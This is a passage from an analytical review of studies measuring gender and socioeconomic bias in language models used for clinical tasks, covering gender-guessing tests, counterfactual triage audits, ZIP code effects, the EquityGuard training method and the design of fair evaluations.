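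Occupation had some of the strongest links to the models' gender guesses. Most models associated manual workers ("ouvriers") with men and clerical, sales and service staff ("employés") with women. They also tended to associate farming with men and homemaking with women. Outside occupation, being retired was associated with male guesses, with odds ratios from 1.31 to 2.95, and being a student with female guesses, with odds ratios above 5.84. Several models associated smoking and drinking with men.

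Many of these links exist in the French population. Insee's *Professions et secteurs d'activité* (2019), from the national statistics institute, gives the share of working men and women in each occupational group in 2018. Among women, 42.7% were "employés" and 8.3% were "ouvriers". Among men, the shares were 12.6% and 31.7%. These percentages can be turned into odds ratios and set beside those of the models:

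| Link | Models | French workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Manual workers and men | 1.36 to 17.64 | 5.1 |
| Clerical, sales and service staff and women | 1.58 to 7.97 | 5.2 |

The comparison is rough because many of the Nantes patients had retired from jobs they held decades ago, and the models' ratios count "uncertain" as neither male nor female. Still, the real figures lie well inside both ranges. A model with a ratio of 17.64 probably exaggerates the link between manual work and being male, while one with a ratio of 1.36 understates it.

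### Nine people and the same records

Ngo and colleagues gave 100 of the records, half of them about men, to nine college-aged people at a French university. Five relied on stereotypes, and four mostly stayed near "uncertain". As a group, the nine associated manual workers, tradespeople and business owners with men, and homemakers and clerical, sales and service staff with women. The models made similar associations, but slightly weaker ones for the occupations linked with men.

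Both people and models also linked being widowed with men, even though women tend to outlive their husbands and most widowed people are women. The field name "Veuf" may explain this, because it means "widower" and anyone who reads it literally would assume the patient is a man. If so, part of the apparent shared stereotype comes from the wording of the form.

The researchers included nine students to show that the method works on people as well as on software, and don't claim that the students represent the public. Testing the students also gave the researchers a standard for hospitals, which they advise to choose models at least as neutral as human judges.

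### When a good guess counts as bias

For one patient, a retired secretary, a model answers "probably female". This guess is reasonable, since Insee reports in a release for the Bourgogne-Franche-Comté region that women make up 96% of secretaries, but the score still counts it as a deviation of two points. A model that guessed all 958 patients' genders correctly and answered only 1 or 7 would score 3, the worst possible result.

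Whether that is a flaw depends on the definition of bias. *Women do not have heart attacks!* (Ducel, Hiebel and colleagues, 2025) compares two definitions in a study of French clinical cases written by language models. An unbiased model could be one that produces men and women equally often when nobody specifies the gender, or one that matches the real share of men and women with each disease. The models tested did neither. Without a stated gender, 64% of the cases were about men and 34% about women, and for heart attacks there were eight times as many men as women, although men make up about 60% of real heart attack patients. Ducel and colleagues don't regard the real shares as ideal either, because doctors underdiagnose some diseases in women.

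The Nantes score follows the first definition, with "uncertain" as the only neutral answer. That suits an auditor who thinks a medical system should never infer gender from a job. An auditor who wants to know whether a model exaggerates real differences needs the second definition, and the Nantes annotations already include the data for it, each patient's gender. Ngo and colleagues used this data to describe the sample but don't report how often the models' guesses were right. They could also use it to check calibration. If only 55% of the patients whom a model calls "probably female" are women, for example, the model is overconfident.

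### From a guess to a clinical decision

Doctors don't need a language model to guess a patient's gender from social facts, since the hospital has it on file. Ngo and colleagues answer that they made the task artificial so they could isolate a stereotype and measure it. To connect the task to patient care, they give an example in which a model was told that a patient was male and still suggested menstrual problems as a diagnosis. Ducel and colleagues found a similar failure in about 12% of their generated cases, which didn't match the gender in the instructions. But neither result shows that a model with a high score on the Nantes test is more likely to make such mistakes.

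Simple bias tests may not predict how a model behaves on realistic tasks. Lum and colleagues compared simple tests of gender and occupation with more realistic tasks, such as writing bedtime stories or exercises for people learning English. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three simple tests, but it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons on the realistic tasks, about what you'd expect from picking a size at random. Results on the realistic tasks didn't agree with one another either, so a good result on one was little help in predicting the result on another.

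Ngo and colleagues reply that their test isn't the kind that Lum and colleagues criticise, because it uses real patients' records and places the model in a medical setting. This is only partly convincing, since nobody in a clinic would ask the question that the test asks. Ngo and colleagues present the test as a complement to other evaluations, not a replacement. They also acknowledge that they used one hospital and one prompt, and that they didn't study how social facts combine. A model may respond differently to a retired nurse who lives alone than to a working nurse with three children, and a single odds ratio for nurses wouldn't show the difference.

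A model that always declines to guess a patient's gender would get a perfect score of zero on the Nantes scale, but its diagnoses could still differ by sex. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues gave four other models 50 invented cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini called 70% of the patients female when it had to choose, but always abstained when it was allowed to. When the researchers stated the sex and asked for the five most likely diagnoses, its lists for the male and female versions of a case contained different conditions 78% of the time. Some of that difference is random, since the lists also diverged more when the researchers raised the setting that makes a model's answers more varied.

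## Changing one social fact in a case to test a language model

Tsintsiper and colleagues used a counterfactual test, in which researchers change one fact about a patient and compare a model's answers. The same method works for housing, employment or family support. In subgroup audits, the groups may also differ in age or illness. A counterfactual test avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the same case. Because the researcher invents the social fact, the result describes the model and not any group of patients.

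### How the test works

Take an invented case of a 52-year-old man with a fever and a red, swollen leg. To test whether housing affects a model's advice, a researcher would:

1. Write two versions that differ in one sentence, such as "He lives in his own apartment" and "He is staying in a homeless shelter".
2. Check that the edit hasn't changed the medical facts. "He sleeps outdoors", in January, would add a risk of cold injury.
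3. Ask the same question about each version, such as whether he should go to the emergency department, with a fixed set of answers that a program can count.
4. Run each version many times.
5. Compare the answers and record the direction of any change.
6. Do the same with many other cases.

The repeats matter because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model recommends the emergency department for this man in 70% of runs, wherever he lives. One run of each version will then give different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), which a researcher could mistake for an effect of housing. Even with 100 runs of each version, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese models, ran every prompt 25 times. Other researchers switch off the random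 choice, which makes answers repeatable but doesn't show how likely other answers were.

Adding any sentence to a case can change the model's answer, so it is safer to compare a case with the word "shelter" to one with "apartment" than to one that doesn't mention housing.

Each version of the case also needs a fresh conversation. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), models chose which of two patients should receive treatment. Several shifted towards a patient who was the main carer for a family or had a lower income, despite an instruction to focus on clinical considerations. The shift was usually much smaller when the model couldn't see its earlier answer. The shift also shrank as the difference in expected medical benefit between the patients grew.

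### What extracted attributes can add

Most of these tests add a made-up phrase to a case. A hospital that has run an extractor on its own notes could make more realistic edits, because the saved quotations and their positions show which words to replace. They can also reveal passages that would contradict the edit. If a researcher changes "lives with wife" to "lives alone" but leaves "wife will help with dressings", the model receives a confusing case. The extractor will miss some of these passages, so a person still has to read the edited note.

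The quotations also supply realistic wording, such as "on brother's couch since May" instead of "housing: unstable". The table of extracted values shows which combinations occur among real patients. The study of Chinese models used all 32 combinations of sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, with two values for each. A researcher with a table of real patients could leave out the rarest combinations or give them less weight.

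The table also helps estimate how many patients a bias might affect. Suppose the word "homeless" changes a model's triage answer in 15% of cases and "unemployed" changes it in 5%. At a hospital where 2% of patients are homeless and 10% are unemployed, 10,000 visits would produce about 30 changed answers for homeless patients and 50 for unemployed ones. If the extractor finds only half of the homeless patients, the estimate for that group will be about 15 instead of 30.

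### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

In the largest of these tests, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds and identical clinical details (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation.

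UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that models were much more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health evaluation for patients labelled as unhoused, Black or LGBTQIA+, even when this wasn't clinically necessary. The models more often advised no further testing for low-income patients and more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income ones. A study that combined homelessness and low income into one "disadvantaged" group could have missed both patterns, because homelessness led to more care and low income to less.

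*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple comparisons. They have also persisted in some later systems. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with 32 labels and found no improvement over GPT-4o.

*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* tested OpenEvidence the same way. Tens of thousands of American doctors use this tool daily, and it bases its answers on medical literature. Its advice on urgency, tests and treatment was consistent across 20 labels in 100 cases. But it recommended mental health screening in 78% to 87% of answers about unhoused patients, and in 9% when the case had no label. Some extra screening may be reasonable, since mental illness is more common among unhoused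 people, but a ninefold increase suggests that the label often outweighed the details of the case.

### Signs of poverty and emergency referrals

Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, tested three models on one set of symptoms: two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. These can indicate raised pressure inside the skull, which needs urgent assessment. Wong added a sentence about the patient's insurance, work or housing and ran each version 30 times on each model.

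| Model | Lowest emergency referral rate | Highest emergency referral rate | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% ("nicer" postcode) | 73% (uninsured, or in public housing) | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% (private insurance) | 100% (uninsured) | 37 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87% (two jobs, no insurance) | 100% (uninsured) | 13 |

Wong concludes that signs of poverty raised emergency referrals by 13 to 50 percentage points. The evidence is good for Gemini and Claude but not for GPT. Both ends of GPT's range are for uninsured patients, and the 13-point increase, which Wong treats as only suggestive, is a difference of four answers out of 30.

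Gemini's referral rate more than tripled for the poorer patients, but it didn't rate their symptoms as more dangerous. Its average severity score stayed between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10.

Wong then replaced the explicit statement with a ZIP code, using six pairs of richer and poorer areas. Gemini referred 75.1% of patients from the poorer areas and 63.7% from the richer ones, and the poorer area had the higher rate in all six pairs. None of Gemini's 2,100 answers to prompts with a ZIP code mentioned income, cost, access to care or location, so reading the explanations alone would not have revealed the difference.

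Claude and GPT showed no reliable ZIP code effect, but the test could hardly have detected one. The published gaps and p-values imply that Claude referred more than 99% of these patients to the emergency department and GPT about 98%, which left almost no room for a difference. Similarly, Wong dropped a trial with abdominal symptoms because every patient received an emergency referral.

Telling the models to judge urgency without regard to job, insurance or address removed Claude's 37-point spread and reduced Gemini's from 50 points to 17. The instruction also halved Gemini's average gap between ZIP codes to 5.8 points, but widened the gap for one pair, in the San Francisco Bay Area.

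### Emergency triage for children

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on 352 real visits to a children's emergency department. The models rated each child on the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The researchers then added one phrase about the child's background and asked for a new rating. The prompt told the models to ignore housing, insurance, race and similar facts.

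The researchers first ran each model five times on the same cases with random sampling turned off. One small version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, gave the same rating all five times in only 3.7% of cases, so they excluded it. Among the other nine models, phrases about insurance, income, neighbourhood or housing changed between 5% and 71% of ratings. Neither larger models nor medical ones were consistently more stable.

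The results for Qwen2.5-7B show why direction matters. The counts below follow from the published percentages for the 352 visits.

| Model and added phrase | Rated less urgent | Rated more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen, stable housing | 64 | 2 |
| Original Qwen, unstable housing or homeless | 9 | 55 |
| Qwen trained for triage, stable housing | 12 | 4 |
| Qwen trained for triage, unstable housing or homeless | 5 | 10 |

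The two housing phrases changed almost the same number of the original model's ratings, 66 and 64, but in opposite directions. A study that counted only the number of changes would have missed this difference. The more dangerous error here may affect housed children, whose ratings became less urgent when the phrase saying they had a home was added.

The second version of Qwen, which Aljohani and colleagues had trained on triage cases, was the most stable model on these phrases. A model that rated every child 3 would be perfectly stable too, so the researchers also added medical findings that should make a case more urgent. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the trained model raised the urgency in every case and the original did so in 86%. They report this check only for the two Qwen versions, so it is unclear whether MedLLaMA2-7B, which was nearly as stable, responds to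 relevant medical findings or ignores whatever is added.

### One case in three voices

Social circumstances can also affect how a patient describes an illness. Choudhury and Saha (2026), in *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support*, used 300 multiple-choice medical cases, each written in three patient voices with the same correct answer. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 with three kinds of prompt, which produced 8,100 answers. With a plain prompt, the largest model answered 56.3% of the questions correctly. By case, its results were:

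| Result across the three voices | Cases |
|---|---|
| Right every time | 121 (40%) |
| Right for some voices, wrong for others | 96 (32%) |
| Same wrong answer every time | 51 (17%) |
| Different wrong answers | 32 (11%) |

In 96 cases, nearly a third of the total, the model answered correctly when the case was written in one voice but incorrectly when it was written in another. Telling the model to ignore writing style and background unless they were clinically relevant reduced the number only to 95.

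These results show that the models are sensitive to wording, but not that they are biased against poorer or less educated patients. The study doesn't link the voices to particular social groups or compare them with three rewordings in the same voice. No physician checked that the versions were medically equivalent. The models had at most seven billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, so larger models may be more consistent.

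### EquityGuard, an attempt at a remedy

Prompt instructions have only partly reduced bias. According to UCSF, prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases in the study by Omar, Soffer and colleagues. Ji, Ma and colleagues tried to change the model itself with a training method called EquityGuard in *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models* (2024).

Software first searched medical exam questions and patient descriptions for mentions of race, sex and social circumstances. The researchers then altered these facts to create several versions of each text. During training, the model compared three versions at a time: a neutral one, one with a single added fact, and one with further or different facts. The training minimised the sum over all such triplets of:

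max(0, m + d(neutral, one fact) − d(neutral, more facts))

Here d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, and m is a margin, set at 1. The formula pulls the first two versions together, so that the added fact has less influence on the answer, but it pushes the third version away. In one of the paper's examples, the neutral question is about a patient with diabetes, the second version makes the patient African American, and the third adds a low income. All three should have the same answer, yet the training rewards the model for treating the low-income patient's question as different.

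The results were mixed. The trial-matching score in the table (out of 100) measures how well the model ranked suitable clinical trials near the top of a list of ten.

| Task and added fact | Llama 3 8B, without → with EquityGuard | Mistral, without → with EquityGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Trial matching (higher is better) | | |
| Homeless | 66.8 → 71.3 | 65.4 → 68.8 |
| Unemployed | 83.4 → 87.4 | 70.7 → 75.5 |
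| Low income | 81.3 → 89.8 | 73.4 → 56.7 |
| Disabled | 79.1 → 59.9 | 50.4 → 56.9 |
| Wrong answers to medical questions (lower is better) | | |
| Homeless | 31.6% → 29.4% | 32.9% → 31.0% |
| Unemployed | 18.5% → 18.8% | 19.2% → 15.2% |
| Low income | 18.4% → 12.7% | 19.8% → 14.2% |

Ji and colleagues conclude that EquityGuard makes performance more uniform. Performance did become more uniform across racial groups in trial matching, but the range of Llama's scores across six social categories grew from 26 points to 30. On medical questions, Llama's error rate for homeless patients exceeded its baseline rate by 11.0 points without EquityGuard and by 10.1 points with it. Most of the improvement for homeless patients therefore came from better answers overall.

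### When a different answer is good care

A model that always ignored social facts would pass most of these tests and give some patients bad advice. Suppose a woman who sleeps in a car is leaving hospital with a new prescription for insulin. Unopened insulin is normally kept in a refrigerator, but that advice is useless to her, so she needs a different plan for storing it. However, a model would be wrong to treat her diabetes as less urgent because she is homeless.

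Wong considers a similar defence of the emergency referrals. The referral may be a sensible adjustment, because an uninsured patient may be unable to see a specialist next week, while an American emergency department must treat patients even if they can't pay. Clinicians also consider such circumstances when they plan a discharge. Wong replies that a ZIP code doesn't show what care a particular patient can get, and that a patient can't correct an assumption the model never mentions.

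Wong's most convincing reply is that anyone with these symptoms needs urgent assessment. Gemini referred only 58% to 72% of patients from the richer ZIP codes, and better access to a specialist doesn't justify not referring the rest. Wong doesn't score the answers as right or wrong, but this argument implies that the right answer is to refer every patient.

Experts may disagree about when a change in the patient's details should change the model's answer. In *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024), physicians and health equity specialists compared a Google model's answers to pairs of questions that differed in the patient's identity or circumstances. They also judged whether the ideal answers should differ, and the equity specialists said yes more often than the physicians did. When raters thought the ideal answers were the same, they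 reported more bias if the model's answers differed. There was no clear pattern when they thought the ideal answers should differ, and the researchers say their method needs more work for such cases.

A study can reduce this problem by deciding what should change before anyone runs the model. For the woman with diabetes, a panel might agree on these rules:

| Part of the answer | Should it change if she is homeless? |
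|---|---|
| Diagnosis and urgency | No |
| Need for treatment | No |
| Choice and timing of insulin | Perhaps, if her meals are irregular |
| Storage advice | Yes, if she has no refrigerator |
| Follow-up arrangements | Yes, if she has no phone or postal address |

The panel should include people who treat homeless patients. Its members should first answer separately, as annotators do, to show where they disagree. The study can then report how often the model changed something it should have left alone and how often it failed to make a needed adjustment. The case should also state the practical problem, such as the lack of a refrigerator. A shelter may have one, and a model that assumes otherwise is relying on a stereotype, even if its advice sounds considerate.

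Some studies decide part of the correct answer before testing a model. Bhansali (2025) wrote two epilepsy cases with answers based on clinical guidelines, gave each version of the cases to six models ten times, and measured bias as the difference in the models' accuracy between patients of high and low socioeconomic status. Aljohani and colleagues separated phrases that should never affect urgency, such as those about housing, from phrases that sometimes might, such as "concerns about safety at home", and left the second kind out of their main averages.

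Accuracy can mislead when every case has the same right answer. *Robust or Suggestible?* (Liu, Zhang and Bala, 2025) added housing, employment and marital status to 1,000 reports of side effects in cancer patients and asked whether the side effect would happen. The side effect had happened in every report, so the right answer was always "yes". In the role of a general practitioner, ChatGPT-4o was right for 76.3% of homeless patients and 51.8% of homeowners. This gap may only reflect a tendency to predict more harm for homeless people, since one of the model's explanations was that homelessness may increase the risk of an overdose. Cases without the side effect would have shown whether it also raised more false alarms for homeless patients. The prompt also gave "yes" as the answer without social information and told the model to re-evaluate it using the new fact, which probably encouraged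 it to change its answer.

### Invented cases and real notes

Invented cases are easy to control and share. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, built 100 of them from established frameworks for diagnosing dizziness. But invented cases are usually tidier than real notes, which may be incomplete or contradict themselves. Aljohani and colleagues ran their test on both real visits and 245 teaching cases in the style of the triage handbook, so the two sets of results can be compared directly. The table shows how often a phrase about insurance, income, neighbourhood or housing changed the rating.

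| Model | Real visits | Handbook cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained for triage | 5% | 4% |
| MedLLaMA2-7B | 7% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 13% |
| MedGemma-4B-IT | 20% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26% | 10% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | 41% | 32% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% | 29% |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | 71% | 72% |

Eight of the nine models changed their ratings less often on the handbook cases than on real visits, three of them less than half as often. Handbook cases are written to have a clear answer, so a stray phrase is less likely to change the decision. A hospital that tested a model only on such cases could underestimate how often social facts would affect the model's advice. Even the figures for real visits may be too low, because the researchers chose visits with fairly complete records.

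The added phrases weren't realistic, though, because they appeared in standard wording under a separate heading after the case. This may make them more noticeable than a remark in a social history. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, also altered real emergency records, but changed only sex and race.

Of the studies in this section, only EquityGuard reports using software to find social facts in a text before changing them. Its texts were exam questions and case descriptions, not a hospital's own notes, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the software could miss or misidentify social facts. The Nantes gender-guessing test started from real social histories, but people had labelled them and the question wasn't clinical.

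A hospital could combine these approaches by using an extractor to find a few hundred notes that mention housing, having a person edit them, and asking the model the question that the hospital's clinicians would ask. Extraction errors would matter less here than in a subgroup audit, because the editor reads every note and can discard false matches, such as a note about a patient who volunteers at a shelter. But the editor never sees the notes that the extractor missed, so the test would still underrepresent patients whose homelessness is described only in unusual wording.
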